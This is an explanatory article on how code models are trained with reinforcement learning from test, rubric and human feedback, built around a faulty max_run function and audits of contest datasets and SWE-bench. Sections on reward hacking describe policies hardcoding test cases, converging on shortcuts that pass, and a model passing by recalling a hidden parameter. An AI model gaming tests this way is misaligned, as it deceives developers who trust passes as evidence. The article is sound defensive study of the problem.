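# How programs are annotated to train code models with reinforcement learning

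## How a code model learns from feedback

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. It gains most of its ability by learning to predict the next token (a word, a symbol or a piece of one) in a very large body of text and code. Developers then usually train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs, each program gets a score, and the scores are used to adjust the model's parameters slightly. Each score is based on an annotation, which is a judgement of the program that comes from a person, from another model or from running the code.

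Annotations vary widely in detail and price. Running four tests on a short function takes a fraction of a second and shows whether the function works on those four inputs. A programmer who reads the function and marks the faulty line gives more precise feedback but charges by the hour. Whether the extra detail is worth the price depends a good deal on how training uses the annotation.

### A faulty function

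Suppose a code model is asked to write a function `max_run(nums)` that returns the largest sum of any contiguous, non-empty run of numbers in a list. It might produce the following code.

```
1  def max_run(nums):
2      best = 0
3      cur = 0
4      for x in nums:
5          cur = max(x, cur + x)
6          best = max(best, cur)
7      return best
```

As the loop moves through the list, `cur` holds the largest sum of a run ending at the current number, and `best` holds the largest sum so far. The function correctly returns 6 for [1, 2, 3], 4 for [2, −1, 3] and 5 for [5]. For [−2, −1] it returns 0, but the correct answer is −1 because a run has to contain at least one number.

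Line 2 is the natural line to blame. It starts `best` at 0, which is higher than the sum of any run of negative numbers, and starting it at minus infinity fixes the function. The 0 in line 3 looks just as suspicious but is harmless, because line 5 takes the larger of `x` and `cur + x`. Line 2 is wrong only because the task requires a non-empty run. In a common variant that allows an empty run, 0 is the right answer for −2, −1, and all seven lines are correct. A programmer could also leave line 2 alone and handle all-negative lists separately before line 7, so even in a function this short, which line to blame is partly a matter of convention.

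### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a task, the policy assigns a probability to every possible next token, samples one, appends it, and repeats until the program is complete. Each program sampled this way is called a rollout. Each rollout gets a reward, a number computed from its annotation. Training then updates the policy's parameters to make the tokens in high-reward rollouts more likely. The slightly changed policy writes new programs, and the cycle repeats.

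Training tries to raise J, the average reward over tasks and rollouts. The policy gradient gives the direction in which to change the parameters:

∇J = E[ Σₜ Aₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the task together with the tokens written so far, aₜ is the next token, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave it. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the parameters that would make this token more likely. The advantage, Aₜ, is how much better the rollout went after this token than expected. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a positive advantage makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The sum runs over the tokens of a rollout, and E is the average over many rollouts.

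Comparing the reward with the expected reward matters because a raw reward means little by itself. A score of 0.75 is better than expected for a policy that usually gets 0.2 on the task and worse than expected for one that usually gets 1. Subtracting the expected reward makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average. Annotations enter the formula only through Aₜ, so what an annotator knows about a program has no effect on training unless it affects Aₜ.

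Two algorithms for computing the advantage dominate. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO. For language models, PPO uses a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from each partial program. In the simplest form, a token's advantage is the reward received at that token plus the change in the prediction, Aₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). PPO also clips its updates, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20% in one round.

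*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which omits the value model, a network typically about as large as the policy. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same task and subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward: Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G). The original version also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. According to Wolfe's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, developers usually pair GRPO with rewards that a program can check and PPO with rewards learned from people, though either algorithm works with either kind of reward.

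### One reward for every token

Suppose the policy answers the `max_run` task with four rollouts: two correct programs, the faulty function, and a program whose body is just `return sum(nums)`. If the reward is 1 for passing all four tests and 0 otherwise, the group mean is 0.5, so the correct programs have an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. Every token in the faulty function gets that −0.5, including not only the 0 in line 2 but also all of line 5, which is correct.

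When GRPO uses an outcome reward, a single reward for the finished program, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove this in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. Only the last token earns a reward, so the reward still to come is the same from every token, and GRPO subtracts the same group mean from it at every position.

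As code models improve, fewer of their programs crash and more run to the end with one small mistake, such as an incorrect condition. Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026) point out in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* that the penalty for such a mistake then falls on long stretches of correct code.

Credit assignment means working out which parts of a program raised or lowered its reward. PPO can in principle do some of this. If the value model predicts a reward of 0.5 before the 0 in line 2 and 0.1 after it, that token alone has an advantage of −0.4, and the lines after it have advantages close to zero. But the value model has to learn those predictions from rollouts whose only reward arrives at the last token, which *DeepSeekMath* gives as a reason that accurate values for every token are hard to get.

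Mishra and colleagues seem to overstate the problem a little when they call GRPO's uniform credit a failure, because their own derivation starts from an estimate that is noisy but correct on average. Over many rollouts, `for x in nums` appears about as often in good programs as in bad ones, so the updates that raise and lower its probability roughly cancel. Starting `best` at 0 appears mostly in programs that fail, so the updates against it accumulate. Given enough rollouts, an outcome reward can teach the policy to avoid line 2 without anyone marking it. A mark on line 2 could teach much of the same lesson from a single program. The case for labelling lines depends on how many rollouts such a mark saves and whether they would have cost more than the mark.

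However, more rollouts do not always help. When all the programs in a group get the same reward, as happens with tasks that the policy always or never solves, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task in that round. In groups with mixed results, the rarer result gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude. If one of sixteen rollouts succeeds, it gets +0.94 and each of the fifteen failures gets −0.06.

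### Where the reward comes from

Training requires an enormous number of annotations. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each update used 64 tasks with 16 rollouts per task, and each run took 768 updates, for a total of 786,432 programs per run. No team of programmers could read that many during training, so the reward has to be computed automatically. People contribute beforehand, by writing the checks or by supplying judgements for a model to imitate.

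Execution feedback is annotation that comes from compiling the program or running it on tests. Early systems such as CodeRL trained on test results, and *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, found that execution still supplies most rewards for software tasks. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes test rewards as potentially slow, sparse and misleading, and compares them with rewards that need no execution. A static check, which inspects the code without running it, improved three of the four models and cut training time by up to half for some. It would not catch the fault in `max_run`, because that code is well-formed Python.

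Some qualities, readability for instance, have no test. For these, developers train a reward model, a model that learns from a set of annotations to predict the reward of new programs. Annotations made by people are human feedback, and the standard recipe for using them comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The rankings, split into pairs, trained the reward model, and PPO then trained the policy to raise the reward model's score. For each pair the reward model minimises

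−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where r is the reward model's score, x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer that the labeller preferred and y⁻ the other one. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the labeller prefers y⁺, and the loss falls as that probability rises. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, on prompts that were mostly general writing and questions. A reward model trained this way inherits a fair number of judgements that another labeller would have reversed.

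With AI feedback, another model judges the answers instead of people. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) report in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that this greatly reduces the cost of annotation at comparable performance. Their finding is about language models in general, and it may not hold when the judge has to notice a small mistake in code, such as a badly chosen starting value.

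Researchers mostly measure the result of training by pass@1, the share of tasks solved with one sampled program per task. A single sample per task gives a noisy figure, so *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) sampled 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of hand-written programming problems. If c of n programs pass, the estimate of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples passes, is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. For k = 1 this reduces to c/n, so the four rollouts above give 2/4, or 0.5. A program counts as solving a task if it passes the unit tests, so `max_run` would count as solved on a benchmark whose tests don't include an all-negative list.

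Training against an imperfect check also invites reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task better. The grading rubric for code in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) counts any way of passing the tests without solving the task as a hack, including hardcoding the tests. For `max_run`, one extra line that returns −1 when the input is exactly −2, −1 would be enough. The function would then pass all four tests and earn the full reward, but still return 0 for the list −3, −1. Reward models can be exploited in the same way, since they only approximate the labellers. The InstructGPT recipe therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts from the model it started as.

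### What an annotator can label

An annotator can label a test suite, a whole program, a pair of programs or a single line. The table shows the crudest version of each kind of label, applied to `max_run`.

| Unit | What the annotator supplies | Annotation of `max_run` |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Inputs with their correct outputs | Reward 0 if every test must pass; 0.75 as a pass rate |
| Whole program | A verdict on the finished program | "Wrong" |
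| Pair | A choice between two programs for one task | Loses to a correct rival |
| Line | A mark on each line | Line 2 wrong, the other six right |

With a test suite, the annotator never sees the rollout. They write the inputs and outputs once, and the suite then labels every program that the policy produces for the task. The pass rate gives the faulty function, which is one value away from correct, the same 0.75 as `return sum(nums)`, which ignores the problem, even though it seems the more generous and informative of the two rewards. `return sum(nums)` scores this well because the best run is the whole list in each of the three tests it passes. The pass rate can even reward the mistake. If the other three programs in a group of four fail every test, the group mean is about 0.19 and the faulty function has an advantage of about +0.56, so the 0 in line 2 becomes more likely along with the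 rest of the program.

Li and colleagues compared the pass-rate reward with the all-or-nothing reward across three models and two algorithms and found no reliable gain from the pass rate. In their main comparison, on a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, pass@1 was 40.9% with the pass rate and 40.6% with the all-or-nothing reward. When the model had sixteen attempts at each task, the pass rate did worse, at 55.6% against 57.6%. The more detailed reward probably helped so little because the number of tests a program passes can be a poor guide to how close it is to being correct.

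A person or model has to read the whole program to give a verdict on it. That reader can catch a fault that no test covers, but can also miss one that a test would have caught. As a reward, the verdict "wrong" gives no more information about `max_run` than the failed test does. Comparing two programs can give a little more. A careful judge would probably prefer the faulty `max_run` to `return sum(nums)`, although both programs are wrong and both pass the same three tests. The comparison records a difference that the tests miss, but it doesn't show whether the preferred program works.

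All of these still reach the policy as one number per program, but line labels do not have to. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO for step-by-step rewards, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later steps. Suppose each line is a step, line 2 has a reward of −1 and every other line has 0. Ignoring normalisation, the tokens in lines 1 and 2 then have an advantage of −1, and those in lines 3 to 7 have 0. The five correct lines after the error are not penalised, but the `def` line, which is also correct, is penalised because its advantage includes the reward for line 2. The line labels can come from people or, during training, from a process reward model, which scores a program line by line.

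Masud and colleagues propose assigning rewards to the smallest unit for which the feedback is trustworthy. For `max_run`, a mark on line 2 would be trustworthy only if annotators notice the word "non-empty" in the task, leave the harmless 0 in line 3 unmarked, and agree that the fault is the starting value rather than a missing special case before line 7.

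## Writing unit tests and checking that they label correctly

Once developers have written a suite of unit tests, they only have to run it to label each new rollout. In the training runs by Li and colleagues, which covered 3,521 tasks, each suite labelled about 223 programs on average. But a test that expects the wrong output mislabels rollouts in every round, and nobody reads the individual labels.

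Careful developers check a test suite before they train a model with it. They choose tasks, write or generate tests, run the tests on programs they already know are right or wrong, count how many the tests mislabel, and repair the suite.

### Choosing tasks and writing inputs

Most large collections start from programming contests, because contest sites publish problem statements and submissions with verdicts. The sites rarely publish their tests, so dataset builders have to make their own. A usable task needs a statement that settles what counts as correct, a reference solution (a program known to be correct) and preferably some correct and incorrect submissions. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) started from CodeContests, a widely used collection of 13,610 problems, and kept 11,690. The removed problems included those with no correct submission, no stated input range or a statement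 that makes sense only with a picture.

If the statement for `max_run` left out the word "non-empty", a test on [−2, −1] would fail some programs that solve the task as written, whichever expected output it used.

*AutoCode* (2025) combines three kinds of input: every combination of small values, large random inputs, and inputs designed to defeat a particular wrong approach. They differ greatly in how well they catch the fault in line 2 of `max_run`. There are 155 lists of one to three whole numbers between −2 and 2, and the 14 that contain only negative numbers all expose the fault. With random lists, if every number is equally likely to be positive or negative, only about one in 1,024 lists of ten numbers is entirely negative, so a hundred such tests would miss the fault about 91% of the time. A programmer who considers what could go wrong with a starting value of 0 can catch the fault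 with one test, a list of negative numbers.

Large inputs catch a different fault, slowness. A version of `max_run` that adds up every possible run gives the right answer on short lists but takes far too long on a list of a million numbers, so its label depends on the time limit. Li and colleagues set the limit at three times the reference solution's running time, but never less than 10 seconds or more than 30.

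A language model can't type out a list of a million numbers, so Wang and colleagues had a model write a generator, a program that produces inputs from settings such as length and range. The model also wrote about 20 commands that run the generator with different settings, and the reference solution supplied the expected outputs. A second model-written program, the validator, checked each input against the limits in the problem statement and reported any violation, so that the model that wrote the generator could correct it. For `max_run`, a validator should reject the empty list, because two correct programs may well behave differently on it.

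Validators also have faults. Wang and colleagues ran each one on the sample inputs in the problem statement. This check exposes a validator that rejects valid inputs, but not one that fails to enforce a limit. People overlook limits too, and Wang and colleagues mention an incorrect test that professional problem setters let into the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest.

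Some tasks also have more than one correct output for the same input. If `max_run` had to return the run itself rather than its sum, both [3] and [3, −3, 3] would be correct for the input [3, −3, 3], and a test that stores only one of them would reject correct programs that return the other. Such tasks need a checker, a program that tests whether an output is correct.

### Measuring false passes and false fails

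*AetherCode* (2025) measures a suite by two rates:

true-pass rate = correct programs that pass / all correct programs

true-fail rate = wrong programs that fail / all wrong programs

A low true-pass rate means many correct programs fail the tests (false fails), usually because some of the tests are wrong. A low true-fail rate means many incorrect programs pass (false passes), usually because the tests leave cases out. The table shows the all-or-nothing reward for each of the four rollouts from the earlier example under three versions of the `max_run` suite.

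| Suite | Each correct program | Faulty `max_run` | `return sum(nums)` | True-pass rate | True-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four tests | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Without [−2, −1] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Expecting 0 for [−2, −1] | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

Without the all-negative test, the faulty function earns full reward, so all four rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. If a fifth rollout crashed, the faulty function would get an advantage of +0.2, the same as the correct programs. The wrong expected output is worse because it gives the faulty function an advantage of +0.75 and each correct program −0.25, so training reinforces the fault.

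The main problem with early benchmarks was false passes. HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short Python problems, had only a few hand-written tests per problem. Wang and colleagues credit the 2023 system EvalPlus with identifying the problem and adding tests by mutation (altering and recombining existing inputs). *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) had already used mutation to add tests to CodeContests, which it introduced. The new tests and a filter that removed problems with thin test coverage cut the estimated rate of false passes from 62% to 4%.

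Mutation can produce inputs that violate the limits in a problem statement, and the added tests caused false fails. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran the CodeContests suites on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, the suite rejected at least one of them. Some tests accepted only one of several valid outputs, and others used invalid inputs, such as zero where the statement specifies a positive number. Wang and colleagues later ran their validators on all 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, and 67.1% passed.

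They also ran the suites on 1.72 million contest submissions with known verdicts, which took more than 300 million program executions. Of the 10,166 problems they examined, more than 4,000 had a suite that failed at least 90% of the correct programs and at least 90% of the wrong ones. A policy will usually earn zero reward on these problems whether or not it solves them.

The 4% figure for false passes doesn't hold for the whole dataset either. The coverage filter applied only to the validation and test problems, not the training problems. *CodeHacker* (2026) examined 2,000 problems and found that, even after it removed invalid inputs, the CodeContests tests rejected only about 77% of the wrong programs.

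### Repairing the suite and training on it

Programs already known to be right or wrong can help repair tests as well as measure their accuracy. *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5 write a test generator for each problem, then ran the resulting tests on the problem's correct and wrong submissions. It showed GPT-5 which correct programs had failed, which wrong ones had passed, and any error logs. GPT-5 identified likely causes, edited the generator and replaced weak commands. The cycle stopped when the tests passed at least 95% of the correct programs and failed at least 90% of the wrong ones, or after three rounds.

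Cai and colleagues compared the result with the original CodeContests, three sizes of CodeContests+, and HardTests, a dataset of deliberately tricky inputs. They also trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each dataset with GRPO and measured pass@1 on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. The "gap" column below is the true-pass rate plus the true-fail rate minus 100. With an all-or-nothing reward, this is 100 times the difference between the average reward for a correct program and that for an incorrect one.

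| Dataset | Tests per problem | True-pass rate | True-fail rate | Gap | Pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardTests | – | 68.1% | 89.2% | 57.2 | 26.5% |
| CodeContests | 96 | 85.2% | 81.5% | 66.7 | 27.1% |
| CodeContests+, small | 25 | 85.7% | 86.0% | 71.7 | 26.5% |
| CodeContests+, large | 97 | 83.8% | 89.4% | 73.2 | 29.6% |
| CodeContests+, medium | 62 | 85.1% | 88.8% | 73.9 | 29.2% |
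| CodeContests-O | 40 | 89.4% | 90.9% | 80.3 | 34.6% |

Adding tests to a suite can only make it stricter. As CodeContests+ grew from 25 to 97 tests per problem, it caught more wrong programs but also rejected more correct ones. One bad test is enough to fail a correct program, and a larger suite is more likely to contain a bad test. If 1% of tests were bad, spread at random, 78% of suites with 25 tests would have no bad tests, but only 38% of suites with 97 would. To catch more wrong programs and reject fewer correct ones, a developer has to add good tests and replace bad ones.

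The repair rounds contributed less than a reader might infer from the table. The first draft of CodeContests-O already had rates of 86.0% and 89.4%, and three rounds of repair added 3.3 and 1.5 points. Part of that gain may not carry over to new programs, because the programs used to guide the repairs came from the same pool as those used to measure the gain.

Pass@1 generally rises with the gap, though one-point differences between rows may well be noise. Cai and colleagues report that training on their dataset gave an improvement of 9.52 points over the model before reinforcement learning. The improvement over training on the original CodeContests is 7.47 points. Training on four of the six datasets left the model below the 29.3% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a publicly available general-purpose model of the same size.

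Wang and colleagues found smaller gains with a 32-billion-parameter model. Their better tests raised pass@1 from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium problems and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones.

Even with a true-fail rate of 91%, many of the programs that pass can be wrong. Suppose a policy solves 10% of its tasks and CodeContests-O labels its programs. Out of 1,000 programs, about 89 of the 100 correct ones pass, and so do about 82 of the 900 wrong ones. Nearly half the programs that earn the reward are wrong. If the policy solves half its tasks, that share falls to about 9%. A pass is therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, where passes are rare and GRPO gives each one a large advantage. The calculation assumes that the policy's mistakes resemble those of human contestants, which may not be true.

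*AetherCode* had experts add to the generated tests, and the resulting tests reached 100% on both rates for the solutions it had collected. That is a strong result for a benchmark, but doing the same for a training set of ten thousand problems would require a great many experts.

### Tests from real software projects

Most professional programming tasks lack the precise statements that contest problems have. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. The benchmark grades the change using tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix, and older tests that check that the change breaks nothing else. Because the developers' tests were written for one particular fix, they often require details that another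 correct fix would lack.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a large effort to screen out such tests by hand. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them to test applicants. Then 93 developers rated 1,699 tasks, with three developers rating each task independently. They scored from 0 to 3 how much the description left out and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of its three raters gave it a 2 or higher on either scale.

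The raters flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. These and other faults ruled out 68.3% of the tasks. One unfair test required a warning whose exact wording was not in the description. OpenAI acknowledges that acting on the most severe of three ratings removes some good tasks, but a developer with plenty of tasks can accept that loss. The score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase was not only due to the screening selecting easier tasks.

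The screening still missed many flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each audited task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required specific implementation details. One suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so solutions without a function of that name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour that the description didn't specify. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three faults.

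The 59.4% covers only tasks that OpenAI chose because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so it is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Still, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, were flawed even though three developers had approved each one. Looking for tasks that a strong model repeatedly fails seems to be a good way to find tests that need a second look, and it takes little extra work because training produces such failures anyway.

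OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that an automated pipeline flagged suspect tasks and five engineers reviewed each one. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example where the task description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two. According to Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, the automated review judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and the engineers judged 249 to be broken. A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This figure may be lower partly because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests let incomplete solutions pass.

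These audits examined benchmarks, but training tasks taken from project histories can have the same faults. A narrow test then rewards the policy for guessing the names the original developers used.

### All-or-nothing or pass-rate reward

Once a suite is sound, its results still have to become a single number. For a task x with K tests, let sₖ(y) be 1 if program y passes test k and 0 otherwise. The pass rate is

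r(x, y) = (1/K) Σₖ sₖ(y)

The pass-rate reward is r itself. The all-or-nothing reward is 1 if r = 1, and 0 otherwise.

Early systems used a few fixed reward levels. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave a program −1 if it didn't compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed any test and +1 if it passed them all. On this scale, the faulty `max_run` and `return sum(nums)` both get −0.3. *CodeRL* also trained a second network, the critic, to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have, and used it to estimate the value of each token. *RLTF* (2023) added finer feedback from error messages, some of which identify a specific line.

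*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PPOCoder, which kept the four levels and added two scores for similarity to a reference solution. One compares the syntax trees of the two programs, and the other compares how data flows between their variables. PPOCoder also used InstructGPT's penalty on drift. The similarity scores give the policy something to learn from when every program fails, but they also reward imitating the reference. The faulty `max_run` differs from a natural reference solution only in its starting value, so it would score almost perfectly on both and could receive a higher total reward than a correct program with an unusual structure.

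Li and colleagues found no reliable gain from using the pass rate as a reward, although it looks like a cleaner way to give partial credit. They investigated why and ruled out a shortage of partial credit, since 47.2% of programs in groups where the rewards differed had a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1. In the main comparison, partial credit helped the policy learn faster at first, but the advantage faded as training went on.

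They then examined the direction of the updates. They took 392 tasks for which no rollout in the group was correct, and had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write a correct program for each. The all-or-nothing reward teaches nothing in such groups. Li and colleagues made one small update with the pass-rate reward and measured how much likelier the correct program became:

Δ = log π′(y\*) − log π(y\*)

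Here y\* is the correct program, and π and π′ are the policy before and after the update. For most tasks Δ was close to zero because the effects of individual rollouts largely cancelled out, with some making the correct program more likely and others making it less likely.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one. Some were near misses that needed a small repair. Others were dead ends, such as programs with the wrong algorithm, programs that were too slow and programs fitted to the tests. Both kinds appeared in 318 of the tasks, and in 36.5% of those the best dead end passed more tests than the best near miss. In one case a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before larger numbers made it run out of time, while a program with a better method and one logical error failed them all. In 57.4% of the 392 tasks, the pass-rate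 reward made at least one dead end more likely and at least one near miss less likely.

These percentages depend on a model's judgement. With a second judge and differently worded instructions, the 36.5% figure stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%, but the 57.4% figure fell as low as 21.5%. The finding that pass rates often rank programs badly is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how often they push the policy in the wrong direction.

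More elaborate versions of the pass-rate reward didn't improve on the all-or-nothing reward, which produced a pass@1 of 40.6%. Giving harder tests more weight produced 40.4%, and using the pass rate for the first third of training before switching to all-or-nothing produced 40.6%. With another model, Qwen3-4B, the plain pass rate lowered pass@1 from 46.4% to 44.2%.

On this evidence, an all-or-nothing reward is the better default if the tests are valid. Three quarters of the training tasks came from a dataset where a reference solution had already passed the tests. If one test in a suite of 40 is wrong, the all-or-nothing reward gives every correct program 0, while the pass rate gives it 0.975 and still ranks it above most wrong programs. Removing the bad test is better than using either reward with the flawed suite.

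### Tests written by models during training

A fixed suite covers only the mistakes that its makers anticipated, so several systems train a model to write tests alongside the one that writes programs. In CURE, a single model learns to do both. *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) explains that CURE uses no reference code and that each role learns from the other's results. However, both roles can share a misunderstanding. If the model wrongly treats 0 as the best sum for an all-negative list, it will write the faulty `max_run` and a test that the function passes.

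Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, point out another weakness. CURE's tester reads the problem description but never the program, so it tends to write generic tests. Their own system, FixAudit, trains an "auditor" that reads the program and looks for an input that breaks it. Given `max_run`, an auditor that noticed the 0 in line 2 could try a list whose best sum is below 0. The auditor proposes an input and an expected output, and earns

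R = V · [ 0.5 · B(P) + 0.5 · Σ B(P′) ]

V is 1 if a reference solution gives the output the auditor expects, and 0 otherwise. B(P) is 1 if the program under examination gives a different output, and the sum counts how many other attempted repairs of the same program the test also breaks. Because V multiplies the other terms, an invalid test scores zero however many programs it breaks. This guards against the shared misunderstanding, but only for tasks that have a reference solution.

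The trained auditor still gets some expected outputs wrong, so when Tang and colleagues trained a "fixer" to repair programs, they showed it the auditor's test only as a hint and based its reward on a separate hidden test suite. A repair received no reward if it broke any test the program had previously passed. With a 7-billion-parameter model, FixAudit averaged 34.7% pass@1 on four contest benchmarks, at least 40% higher in relative terms than other methods built on the same model. It is unclear how much of this gain came from better tests and how much from repeated repair.

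Judging the tests takes additional computing time. A common measure is coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Coverage is useless for `max_run` because the single test [1, 2, 3] runs all seven lines and misses the fault. Mutation testing, a more demanding measure, plants small faults in a program and counts how many the tests detect. Changing the starting value in a correct `max_run` from minus infinity to 0 produces the faulty function, and only a test with an all-negative list detects the change. But mutation testing requires running the tests again for every planted fault.

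Bruches and colleagues trained a model to predict from the code alone whether a test suite will still run after a new test is added, whether coverage will rise and whether the suite will detect more planted faults. Training raised the model's average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, from 0.59 to 0.69. The largest model they tried rated all the samples in under three hours, while building and running everything took several days.

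That accuracy is probably too low for the model to replace execution. It estimated that 27% of the tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash were useful, but execution showed that only 8% were. For GPT-5's tests, the two overall figures were close, at 33% and 36%, but only because errors in different programming languages offset one another. Bruches and colleagues haven't used the model as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a policy could learn to exploit its mistakes. The model seems better suited to discarding weak tests before a developer runs the rest.

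### Programs that pass without solving the task

Reward hacking makes a test suite less reliable during training than it was when the developer measured it. The known-wrong programs used for that measurement came from contestants who were mostly trying to solve the problem. Cai and colleagues found in 2026 that between 9% and 18% of such programs passed, depending on the dataset. In training, a false pass gets the same advantage as a correct program in its group. If a shortcut that passes the tests is easier to find than the solution, the policy can converge on it, and the share of false passes then rises above what the developer measured.

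In Li and colleagues' results, a dead end scored best in 36.5% of tasks. Their dead ends include programs fitted to the tests, so this is a rough upper limit on how often such programs scored best. The true figure is probably much lower, because the dead ends also include slow programs and wrong algorithms.

A model can also pass tests by remembering details that the task description leaves out. In its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes in its written reasoning. This was not a deliberate trick, but the pass is weak evidence that the model could solve an unfamiliar task.

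Hiding the tests from the policy makes them harder to exploit, though the policy can still learn from rewards which shortcuts pass. Changing the tests is a stronger defence. For example, a single new all-negative list would catch a `max_run` hardcoded for [−2, −1]. The generators in CodeContests+ can produce any number of new inputs from new random seeds, so a developer could replace part of the suite each round and keep another part out of training. If the policy's pass rate rises on the training tests but not on the reserved ones, the policy is probably exploiting the suite.

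## Having people or models judge a whole program

Someone who reads a program can object to things that tests rarely check, such as confusing names, a security hole or a feature nobody asked for. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in a C++ project that required writing a function called `LOG_WARNING()`, which prints warnings to the standard error stream, and using it for every warning in the project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function only for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output was correct, but if a developer later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, only the first line of each multi-line warning would go to the new place. Under the task's grading criteria, this flaw is enough to reject the change.

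To turn such objections into labels, a developer first writes a rubric, a list of criteria with rules for scoring them. Several raters then score the same few programs and discuss where they differ, a step known as calibration. After that they work separately, but some programs still go to more than one rater so the developer can measure agreement. People can't read every rollout, so a model then takes over the scoring, either prompted with the rubric or trained on the human scores.

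### Writing a rubric

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode with maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts. The first version of the benchmark has 150 tasks. Each criterion is either a blocker, which a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it, or a non-blocker, such as readability. The score of a program y is in effect

score(y) = B(y) · Σₖ wₖ cₖ(y) / Σₖ wₖ

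where cₖ(y) is 1 if the program meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, wₖ is the criterion's weight, and B(y) is 1 only if the program meets every blocker. Tests and scripts check whatever a machine can settle, including whether the change touches files it should leave alone. A model reads the code and scores the rest.

The table applies a small rubric of this kind, with invented weights, to `max_run`.

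| Criterion | Weight | Correct program | Correct, poor names | Faulty `max_run` | `return sum(nums)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer for every non-empty list (blocker) | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fast enough for a million numbers (blocker) | 0.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear names | 0.2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No unnecessary code | 0.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted sum alone | | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
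| Score with blockers | | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Without blockers, both wrong programs get half the reward because they are fast and tidy. Blockers limit the ranking to programs that work. But as with all-or-nothing test rewards, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every program breaks a blocker. This would probably happen often on tasks like the 50 hardest in FrontierCode, where the best model scored 13.4%.

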